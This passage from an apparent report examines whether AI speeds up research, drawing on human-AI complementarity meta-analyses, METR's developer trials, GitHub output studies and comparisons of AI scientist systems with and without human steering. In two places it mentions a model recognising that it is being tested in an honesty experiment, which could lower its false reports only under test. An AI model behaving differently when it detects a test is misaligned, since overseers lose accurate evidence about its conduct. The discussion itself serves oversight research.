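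AI can probably already meet that stricter standard on some tasks, such as writing research code, so a team benefits from delegating them even if the focus effect is small. The effect matters more for tasks that AI still does somewhat worse than people, where the team accepts lower quality on those tasks in exchange for better human judgment on others.

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) also models judgment as a talent that extra time does not improve. In the model, a person improves a piece of work step by step until no further improvement comes to mind. If the chance of spotting the next improvement is γ, the person makes γ/(1 − γ) improvements on average, which is one at γ = 0.5 and nine at γ = 0.9. A tool makes each improvement more valuable, but in the basic model it leaves γ unchanged. If a tool doubles the value of each improvement, the gap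 between a person with γ = 0.5 and one with γ = 0.9 also doubles, and the weaker judge still makes only one improvement on average. On this account, a laboratory gains more by finding people with good judgment than by giving its present staff more hours to think.

Each account probably applies to different parts of research judgment. Suppose a researcher in the honesty project has two weeks instead of two days to explain a fall in false reports. She could disguise the impossible tasks better, have AI rerun the experiment and check whether false reports stay low. The extra time helps here because she can use it to gather evidence. It helps much less if she never considers that the model might recognise the test. It also helps little with conceptual questions, where she may never get feedback that would show her a mistake.

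People may not spend the freed time on judgment. In Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model, people put less effort into each step once they have a tool, because the tool makes extra effort less worthwhile. In Gans's *But I Like Doing This!*, workers in O-ring jobs can add unpaid time to tasks they find attractive, and an employer who pays for a minimum amount of time on each task can't stop them. A researcher who enjoys designing experiments might use the freed time to design more of them, even though the team is short of people to judge the results.

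Handing over a task can also make someone worse at the tasks that remain. According to *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, doing one task often makes a worker more productive at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. Reading transcripts may be such a task. A researcher who sees only the scores might not learn to recognize an evasive answer as well as she would by reading several hundred transcripts. If she keeps reading them so that she can judge well, AI saves her less time than it seems to.

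Gans wants researchers to find out which effects dominate by recording how much time people spend on each task before and after they adopt AI, and by measuring the quality of their work on the tasks they keep. An alignment laboratory could track hours with ordinary time records. Measuring quality is much harder, because the laboratory would need some way to tell good safety judgments from bad ones.

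## When does a person working with an AI beat the better of the two?

Teams often don't know which partner is better at each task, although the models in the previous section assume that they do. A researcher who suspects that an AI's explanation of a result is wrong, for example, has to decide whether to trust the AI or herself. Hundreds of experiments have studied decisions like this, mostly with much simpler questions.

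The experiments use two standards. The lower one, human augmentation, is met when a person does better with AI than without it. The higher one, complementary team performance, is met when the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. A team can meet the lower standard and fall far short of the higher one. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, cite an experiment in which people trying to spot fake reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. In all eight earlier tasks that they tabulate, people likewise did better with AI than without it, but the AI did better alone.

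*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementary performance, in which a team does better than either the person or the AI alone, as a yes-or-no property of one team on one task. So a laboratory's team might achieve it when reading transcripts but not when designing experiments. Complementarity in the economists' sense doesn't guarantee complementary performance. In the O-ring model, better AI always makes a person's good work more valuable, but the team still does worse than the AI alone if the AI would do the person's task better.

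### What a team needs to beat both partners

A team can beat both partners if they make mistakes on different cases and someone can tell whom to believe when they disagree.

Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and an AI 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, on average:

- both are right on 68 (0.80 × 0.85)
- only the AI is right on 17 (0.20 × 0.85)
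- only the person is right on 12 (0.80 × 0.15)
- both are wrong on 3 (0.20 × 0.15)

The person and the AI disagree on 29 questions. If the team always chose the right answer on these, it would score 97%, higher than either partner alone. The AI is right on 17 of the 29, so always accepting its answer would settle 59% of them correctly and match the AI's score of 85%. To beat the AI, the team has to settle more than 59% correctly. Tossing a coin would give the team 82.5%, less than the AI scores alone. Settling 70% correctly would give it about 88%.

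The possible gain shrinks if the partners tend to get the same questions wrong. In the table, their accuracies stay at 80% and 85% while the correlation between their errors varies.

| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | They disagree | Best possible team score | Disagreements the team must settle correctly to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3% | 29% | 97% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 22% | 93% | 61% |
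| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 90% | 67% |
| 0.84 (the maximum here) | 15% | 5% | 85% | 100% |

In the last row, the person is wrong whenever the AI is. The AI is therefore right in every disagreement, and even a team with perfect judgment can't beat it. Something close to this happened in *Who Should I Trust* (2023), an experiment on helping people decide when to trust an AI. The teams beat both partners by only about 3–4%, because there were few cases that only one partner could handle.

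A better AI also makes the person's job harder. If the AI's accuracy rises to 95% and errors stay independent, the team can gain at most 4 percentage points over the AI alone, and it must resolve more than 83% of disagreements correctly to gain anything.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies these conditions for rules that combine two answers according to each partner's confidence. Such rules work only if the partners tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. An AI that is less accurate overall can therefore be the better teammate if its confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong. In the paper's model, no such rule can beat the better partner once the correlation between the partners' errors passes a threshold. The paper's simple formula for this threshold is exact only for partners who do little better than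 chance, so it gives no reliable figure for partners as accurate as the ones above.

The partners also need a reason to make different mistakes. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites a 2023 taxonomy by Rastogi and colleagues, who argue that designers should identify a concrete source of complementarity, such as access to different information. In the honesty project, the AI might have read every transcript, while the researcher knows that a colleague changed the scoring program last week. When both are judging the same written argument, what the researcher knows that the AI doesn't is less obvious.

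### What the experiments found

The best-known evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

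On average, a person and an AI together beat the person alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.23. By the usual conventions for effect sizes, the gain is medium to large and the loss is small. So if only task performance mattered, it would have been better on average to use the better partner alone.

The average hides large differences:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better partner (g) |
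|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Person stronger than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI stronger than the person | −0.54 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 (not clearly different from zero) |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to two tasks from an earlier study that used the same interface and pool of participants, and an AI with 73% accuracy. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds in pictures, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone.

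The arithmetic from the earlier example gives a rough estimate of how often these people settled disagreements with the AI correctly. If errors were independent and each question had two possible answers, they settled about 60% correctly on the hotel reviews, compared with 69% if they had always sided with the AI. On the birds, they settled about 86% correctly, compared with 61% if they had always trusted themselves. These estimates fit the explanation, but two tasks are too few to establish it.

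The advantage for creative work may come from how these tasks can be divided. Writing a report takes some knowledge that the person has and a lot of routine text that an AI can produce. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, both partners answered the whole question and the person had the final say. Only three of the 106 experiments gave the partners separate subtasks in advance. The average result of those three was positive (0.22), but it is based on only four measurements and could easily be due to chance.

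These experiments are now mostly of historical interest, because few of them involved generative AI. The same researchers' follow-up on generative AI alone (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. The combination beat the person alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better partner by 0.35. This shortfall suggests that more capable AI hasn't solved the problem by itself. It doesn't show that teams have got worse, because the two studies' margins of error overlap and the shortfall shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments.

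Only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone, so most experimenters still can't tell whether their teams would do better without the person. The follow-up also leaves out preprints, and peer review takes time, so it will be slow to reflect the newest models.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combinations did better against both standards when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different subtasks. They call this analysis exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ in other ways. Still, the result points in the same direction as the three early experiments.

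Average accuracy may be the wrong measure for safety decisions, where some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose a developer must decide whether a model is safe to release, and the person and the AI from the first example are each as accurate on unsafe models as on safe ones. The AI alone would approve 15% of unsafe models. If the developer releases a model only when both approve, 3% of unsafe models get through, but the developer also holds back 32% of safe models instead of 15%. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe models, the team is right 82.5% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone, so it fails the test of complementary performance. A cautious developer should still prefer the team because it approves far fewer unsafe models.

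The 2024 meta-analysis allows for cases like this. It recommends measures that account for how serious each type of error is, and it accepts the lower standard where safety rules out full automation or where an AI doesn't share human values. Alignment research fits that description, because leaving it to the AI alone would mean trusting the system whose trustworthiness is in question. Still, the losses show that a person with the final say can make the answer worse.

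### Trusting the AI too much or too little

When a person and an AI disagree, the person can make two kinds of mistakes. Over-reliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In the first example, a person who always defers to the AI gets 12 questions in 100 wrong through over-reliance, and one who never defers gets 17 wrong through under-reliance.

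Telling people to be more sceptical makes them reject more of the AI's wrong answers, but also more of its right ones. Suppose a person accepts the AI's answer in 90% of the disagreements where it is right and rejects it in 50% of those where it is wrong. The team scores 89.3%. After a warning about AI errors, the person accepts 70% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones, and the score falls to 88.3%. The team gains only if the person gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

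Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues showed in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* how much over-reliance on AI can harm skilled professionals' work. They gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic assignments. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. The study first circulated in 2023 and appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026.

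*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), by the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises the journal version. On a product-innovation assignment that GPT-4 could handle, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand-strategy case in which consultants would reach the wrong answer from a spreadsheet unless they also noticed clues in interview notes. The share who got it right was 84.5% without AI, 70.6% with GPT-4, and 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompts. MIT Sloan reported the average drop across the two AI groups, which was 19 points.

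GPT-4 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed the clues in the notes, and consultants tended to follow its analysis to the wrong conclusion. They did worse with AI than without it, so the combination failed even the lower standard. Training in how to use the tool didn't prevent this, and may have made them trust it more. A current model might well solve this case, but it could mislead people in the same way on harder work.

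Bansal and colleagues found that having the AI explain its answers did not significantly improve team performance over simply showing its confidence. Explanations are meant to help people spot bad reasoning, but they made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In the study, 1,626 people judged book and beer reviews or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The teams beat both partners in every condition, so complementary performance is achievable when the partners are well matched.

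This may explain an apparent conflict between the two meta-analyses. The earlier one found no significant benefit from explanations, while the later one found that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it explained its answers. If explanations mainly make people agree with the AI, they will raise scores wherever the AI is usually right, without helping people spot its mistakes.

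Letting people decide which questions to hand to the AI doesn't remove the difficulty, because a person who can't tell that a question is too hard for her won't hand it over. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments on people working with AI agents, lists people's poor assessment of themselves and of the task among the obstacles to good delegation.

### From single decisions to weeks of research

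In a typical experiment, a person sees a question, a few possible answers and the AI's suggestion, then moves on to the next question. A research team has more ways to settle a disagreement. If the researcher and the AI disagree about why false reports fell in the honesty project, they can run another experiment. Through discussion, they can also arrive at an explanation that neither had at first, which isn't possible with a rule that only chooses between their two answers. Guo and colleagues exclude this kind of discussion from their results, so the limits they describe don't apply to it.

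The experiments may also underestimate mixed teams in other ways. Many participants are crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, and they benefited less from generative AI than other participants did. The 2024 meta-analysis excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone. A large alignment project may be such a task, and then the team can beat both partners without being especially good at settling disagreements.

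*AutoAnalysis* is itself a research project in which people and AI divided the work. The researchers fixed the question, the criteria for including papers and the main analyses in advance. AI agents then searched for papers, screened 15,495 records and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An auditing agent from another developer agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it checked and found no wrong statistics in another 30 papers, although models from different developers can make the same mistakes. This division of labour is promising for fairly well-defined tasks, but nobody ran the project with people alone or AI alone for comparison.

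Other features of research suggest that the experiments are too optimistic. A participant in an experiment usually forms her own view, so she can notice when the AI's answer differs. In a long project, a researcher can't disagree with a choice she doesn't know the agent made, such as a file name that reveals the test. A team that divides its work notices fewer disagreements, and it can't settle the ones it misses. AI tools that help people check research are meant to reveal these unnoticed choices.

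Mistakes can also accumulate. If a project depends on 20 independent choices and the AI is right about each with a probability of 85%, it gets all of them right about 4% of the time. A team that settles 70% of disagreements correctly is right about 88% of the time on each choice, and gets all 20 right about 8% of the time. This gain of 3 points per choice doubles the chance of a flawless project, and a loss of the same size from over-reliance would roughly halve it. Real projects can recover from some mistakes, because a strange result often exposes an earlier error.

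Weeks of work with the same AI may teach a researcher where it tends to fail. The experiments offer little evidence on this, since the follow-up meta-analysis can't establish long-term effects on learning or skill. What she learns may also go out of date when the next model arrives. If that model is stronger, she has to settle a larger share of their disagreements correctly to do better than it would alone, a problem also seen in chess.

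A laboratory needs cases with known answers to find out whether its people clear that bar. For research code, it can create them by planting a bug and checking whether the team finds it. For the last row of the honesty project, whether the evidence justifies releasing the model, the laboratory may not learn the right answer until after the release, if at all. Its people could then be making its safety judgments worse, with no record of disagreements that would reveal it.

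## How much faster do AI tools make expert developers and scientists?

People can also misjudge whether an AI is saving them time. In early 2025, a group of experienced software developers believed that AI tools had cut their time on tasks by 20%, but the tools had slowed them down. Most figures for uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise a person's speed or output, come from the people who use the tools, so they may contain the same error. The best evidence is about software, where AI use is furthest advanced. AI now probably makes developers much faster at writing code, but the gain in finished software is far smaller.

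### The trial that found a slowdown

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe a randomised trial they ran at METR with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then tossed a simulated coin to decide whether the developer could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, the developer could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or the number of changes, both of which can rise when AI writes wordier code. This study avoided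 that problem by defining the tasks before the coin toss.

The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The table applies this result to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI and compares it with what people expected.

| Source of the estimate | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 |
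| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers' forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times. They could therefore tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. For example, the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from AI, and the AI was unreliable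 in such large projects and lacked unwritten knowledge about them. Over-optimism about AI was another likely cause, presumably because developers kept using the tools on tasks where the tools didn't help.

The slowdown result is now out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do software tasks that take a person up to about an hour and a half, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released a year later, could do tasks that take up to 12 hours. Even in 2025, the result applied only to experts working on mature code they knew well. An earlier experiment, in which developers wrote a very basic web server, had found a 56% speed-up. The gap between how fast the developers thought they were and how fast they actually were is still relevant, because no later study has measured the effect of AI as cleanly.

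### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

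METR nevertheless believes that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, and that its estimates are probably too low. More developers refused to take part than before because they would have had to do half their work without AI, so the experiment lost the people who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals.

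In METR's surveys, 30% to 50% of the developers who did take part said they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks. Eight take 2 hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. All ten take 56 hours by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 64%. If the developer submits only the first eight, the experiment will show no saving.

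*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of METR's data, gives this explanation some support. It estimates that AI saved 6% of the time overall but 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial gain. AI would presumably have saved even more on the tasks that developers withheld, though nobody knows how much more. The 12% estimate is far below the multiples that enthusiastic users report.

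Coding agents also make it harder to measure how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long the first task had taken. Others left tasks unfinished when the coin toss ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. METR is now changing the design. Options include shorter, more intensive experiments and assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. The second option would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more might refuse to join.

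### Faster work and more valuable work

Self-reports avoid these problems because respondents don't have to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

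The gap arises partly because people use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI made no difference to the other 36 hours, the academic did the week's work 3.9 times as fast (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30). If the website hardly matters, AI added little to the value of that work.

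In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but counting them as four years of engineering would exaggerate their worth, because Anthropic presents them as work that no one would have done without AI.

For the same reason, estimates of time saved are better read as upper limits. In a separate analysis of transcripts, METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff worked 1.5 to 13 times as fast on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026. The author calls these figures a "soft upper bound" and thinks true productivity rose substantially less. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used a similar method on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but had AI models estimate how long the work would have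 taken without AI, which adds another source of error. By these estimates, on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

The survey's figures for value may be too high as well. Respondents put their uplift in March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to what the developers in METR's first trial expected at around that time. Those developers were in fact slower with AI. METR's own staff, who know that result well, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking their answers are more accurate, although the staff may be overcorrecting or doing different work. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

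The sample is also far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to answer a long questionnaire. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this figure weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit.

### What Anthropic reports about itself

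AI companies report larger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code, but AI can produce long code without anyone intending it.

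In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question specified the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude cases like the website. But METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys still think of the tasks they now do with AI, and so overestimate the gain. Anthropic also expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

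These people had a stronger model than most of METR's respondents and more practice with it, so a larger gain is plausible. But they were rating their own company's product from memory, with no comparison group. Their answer is decent evidence that AI helps them a lot, though it is poor evidence for any particular number. METR recommends that companies ask about value instead of speed, and ask managers, who may judge more soberly than the people doing the work.

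Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. Its staff now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### From code written to software used

The clearest measurement of AI's effect on the later stages of software development comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). The paper studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where most open-source developers store and share their code, using public records and Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. It distinguishes three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and autonomous agents that take a task and return the result.

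The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of all three, as a multiple of a developer's earlier output. A commit is a bundle of related changes, a pull request is a proposal to add changes to the project, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Stage | Output after adopting AI tools (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
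| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

With the first two generations of AI coding tools, commits rose by 140% but releases by only 30%, so most of the gain in commits did not carry through to releases. The usual summary compares that 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which is slightly unfair because the 180% includes autonomous agents. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't estimate the agents' effect on releases, because agents can't release software directly.

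Because these developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, Demirer and colleagues matched each one with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier. Developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. People might also adopt new tools just before a busy period, so the researchers ran the same analysis on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects. This makes it more credible that AI caused most of the rise in commits.

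The size of the rise needs careful interpretation, especially for experts, because the estimates average each person's percentage change, and the changes were larger for less active developers. In an example adapted from the paper, a developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2 gains 100%, and one who goes from 100 to 110 gains 10%. The average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more commits. The figures for releases also exclude the majority of developers, because they had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

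Demirer and colleagues use the way the gains shrink to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort needed at the next. This is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. If 0.25 also applied to research and AI did 80% of the work, even unlimited AI work would raise output to only about 1.7 times its current level (0.2^(−1/3)). The 0.25 figure is the best estimate so far for a process in which people have to handle AI's output, but it depends on the assumption that human bottlenecks cause the shrinkage. Some of the shrinkage could instead come from developers using AI to start experimental projects they never meant to release, or from releases that come after the roughly 30 weeks the study followed.

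Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. New apps have become more common since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome Web Store, with little change on SourceForge, an older download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by either downloads or ratings, did not increase on any of the four. A growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. The data can't show whether the apps are poor or people need time to discover them.

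The finding about downloads probably applies less well to alignment research than the finding about releases does. Apps compete for users' limited attention, while a sound safety result can be valuable even if only one laboratory uses it. But people at that laboratory still need time to notice, understand and trust the result.

### More papers or more knowledge?

Evidence about scientists is weaker, because it mostly comes from counting papers. The largest study is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers, published between 1980 and 2025, had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who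 used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

The study is mainly about scientists who adopted machine learning as a research method, not scientists who used AI assistants. The most common AI methods in these papers include older statistical techniques for classifying data and neural networks for analysing images. Large language models are also common, but they have existed for only a few of the 45 years.

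It also can't show that AI tripled anyone's output, because scientists with more money, data and colleagues find it easier both to adopt AI and to publish. Hao and colleagues found that AI users still had an advantage when they compared scientists at similar points early in their careers, and conclude that AI contributed to it. But that comparison can't account for differences in ambition or in access to a good laboratory.

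Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics lie close together, then measured how wide an area a batch of papers spanned. AI papers spanned 4.63% less than other papers, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22% less in the research that followed. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws people towards established problems with plenty of data. The narrowing is small, and AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by much. But the narrowing is worrying for alignment, because the questions that matter most for safety tend to have the least data.

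AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, mainly helps with the design stage of research, so it is a good test of whether a large gain at one stage reaches later ones. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists still determine protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and seem to use the predictions to help them do so. AlphaFold also moved basic research towards neglected topics, as work on proteins whose structure had been unknown rose by 15–40% relative to work on proteins with a known structure. There is no sign yet of a similar shift in early drug development.

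Language models may also change the size of a study instead of its speed. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, compared economics working papers that disclosed AI use with papers by the same economists that didn't. The papers that disclosed it were about a tenth longer, mostly in the appendices, and credited an average of 0.55 more research assistants than the 0.83 credited in the other papers. The difference in assistants appeared only in papers that used AI for tasks such as coding and data work, not in those that used it only for writing.

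One explanation is that economists do more analysis when it takes less effort. Another is that larger projects have more uses for AI and more assistants. Only 468 of the papers in the comparison disclosed any AI use. Research on AI in science often identifies AI users by their prose, but in this study a detector of AI-like writing flagged only about one in seven of the papers that disclosed AI use. That approach can therefore miss most of the people who use AI for the research itself.

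None of these studies assigned AI to scientists at random. In a 2024 paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, claimed that materials scientists at a large company discovered far more materials after the company introduced an AI tool to randomly chosen teams. MIT disavowed the paper in 2025, stating that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Some articles still cite it, but it isn't evidence of how AI affects science.

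### From faster tasks to a faster research programme

Requarth, in *AI won’t fix a broken system*, quotes an analysis that compares speeding up science with AI to "adding lanes to a highway" when a tollbooth causes the delay. Similarly, measurements of AI uplift on individual tasks show which work now takes less effort, but not how much sooner a research programme will answer its questions.

Suppose AI lets the team in the honesty project write its code in a quarter of the time. The team could use the saved time to test the training method on four models instead of one. The project would not finish sooner, but its result would be much more convincing. With the same fourfold uplift on coding, the team could instead write the code for three more projects and have four results waiting for someone to judge them.

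On GitHub, the gains from AI tools shrink between writing code and releasing software. If an alignment team's gains shrank as much, a team that used to finish ten studies a year would make 2.4 times as many commits but finish only 13 studies. The gain in finished studies could easily be smaller, because judging whether a model is safe is harder than deciding whether an app is ready to release. It could also be larger if a laboratory moves people from writing code to judging results, which a volunteer who maintains an open-source project alone can't do.

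Figures for individual uplift can also understate AI's effect on the whole programme. METR notes that they leave out research that AI agents do on their own and any gains from reorganising a company around AI. For example, an agent that runs a project overnight may produce a useful result without making any particular researcher faster.

To measure how much AI helps its research, a laboratory would have to follow whole projects. It could assign some teams to work without AI for a few months, then count how many of each team's conclusions can be independently reproduced. METR's experience suggests that few researchers would volunteer, and the experiment would slow down some of the laboratory's safety work.

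## Do AI scientist systems do better research when people steer them?

AI scientist systems can carry out a whole project, from a question to a written paper, so researchers can run the same system with and without human guidance and compare the papers. This is easier than taking AI away from researchers, which is expensive, but few have done it. The comparisons so far suggest that guidance helps, especially when it corrects both the design of an experiment and the claims drawn from it. None had both enough runs and independent enough judges to show how much it helps.

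### How an AI scientist system works

An AI scientist system is a group of AI agents with different roles, plus tools for searching the literature and running code. Schmidgall, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Laboratory*, describe a typical one, with roles borrowed from a university department:

1. A "PhD student" agent searches for relevant papers and summarises them.
2. It discusses the question with a "postdoc" agent until they agree on a plan.
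3. "Engineer" agents prepare the data and write the code. A language model scores how well the code and its output match the plan, and the system keeps improving the best versions.
4. The student and postdoc agents agree on what the results mean.
5. The student and a "professor" agent write the report.
6. Three reviewer agents criticise it, and the student agent decides whether to finish or go back to an earlier step.

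Automated alignment researchers are systems of this kind applied to alignment.

People can steer an AI scientist system by setting the goal, choosing among ideas, correcting the work midway and judging the result. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) explains why a system might need this steering. The score it optimizes doesn't show which direction to abandon or which result deserves a closer look, so without outside guidance the system tends to make small refinements to its best version so far.

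A proper test of steering would compare the same system, using the same underlying model on the same questions, with and without a person steering it. Two runs on the same question can turn out very differently, so each condition needs several runs. Expert judges should score the papers without knowing which had human help. *pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a system for research on machine-learning theory, recommends also logging every human intervention.

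### The same system with and without guidance

In Agent Laboratory's autonomous mode, a person supplies only the research idea. The system used three OpenAI models to write 15 papers on five questions in this mode, and ten PhD students each reviewed three of them. In co-pilot mode, a researcher checked the work at the end of each stage and could send it back with notes. Each researcher made two papers, one on their own topic and the other on one of the five questions.

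Outside reviewers gave the co-pilot papers 4.38 out of 10 on average, compared with 3.8 for the autonomous papers. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, average about 5.9.

The co-pilot runs used the model o1-mini for almost every step, so the fairest comparison is with the autonomous o1-mini papers, which also averaged 3.8. Reviewers rated the co-pilot papers higher for quality (2.75 out of 4 versus 2.3) and clarity (2.63 versus 2.1), but about the same for significance (2.25 versus 2.2) and contribution (2.13 versus 2.2).

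This is weak evidence even for 2024 models. Within each group of papers, the researchers' average ratings are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests only about four of them took part. They also found the system hard to steer. They rated the experiments in their own papers at 2.38 out of 5, while the PhD students had given those in the autonomous o1-mini papers 3.2. The researchers' comments suggest the agents often didn't carry out what they had in mind.

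*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) made a more detailed comparison, running a 23-stage system on ten machine-learning topics with seven amounts of guidance. Some runs failed because the system did not write a paper when it had no usable results. The last column counts those runs as zero.

| Where the guidance came in | Valid papers (out of 10) | Average score of valid papers (out of 10) | Average with failures as zero |
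|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 8 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Three decisions before the experiment | 8 | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Three decisions after the experiment | 6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Three checkpoints across the project | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Six key decisions, before and after | 8 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

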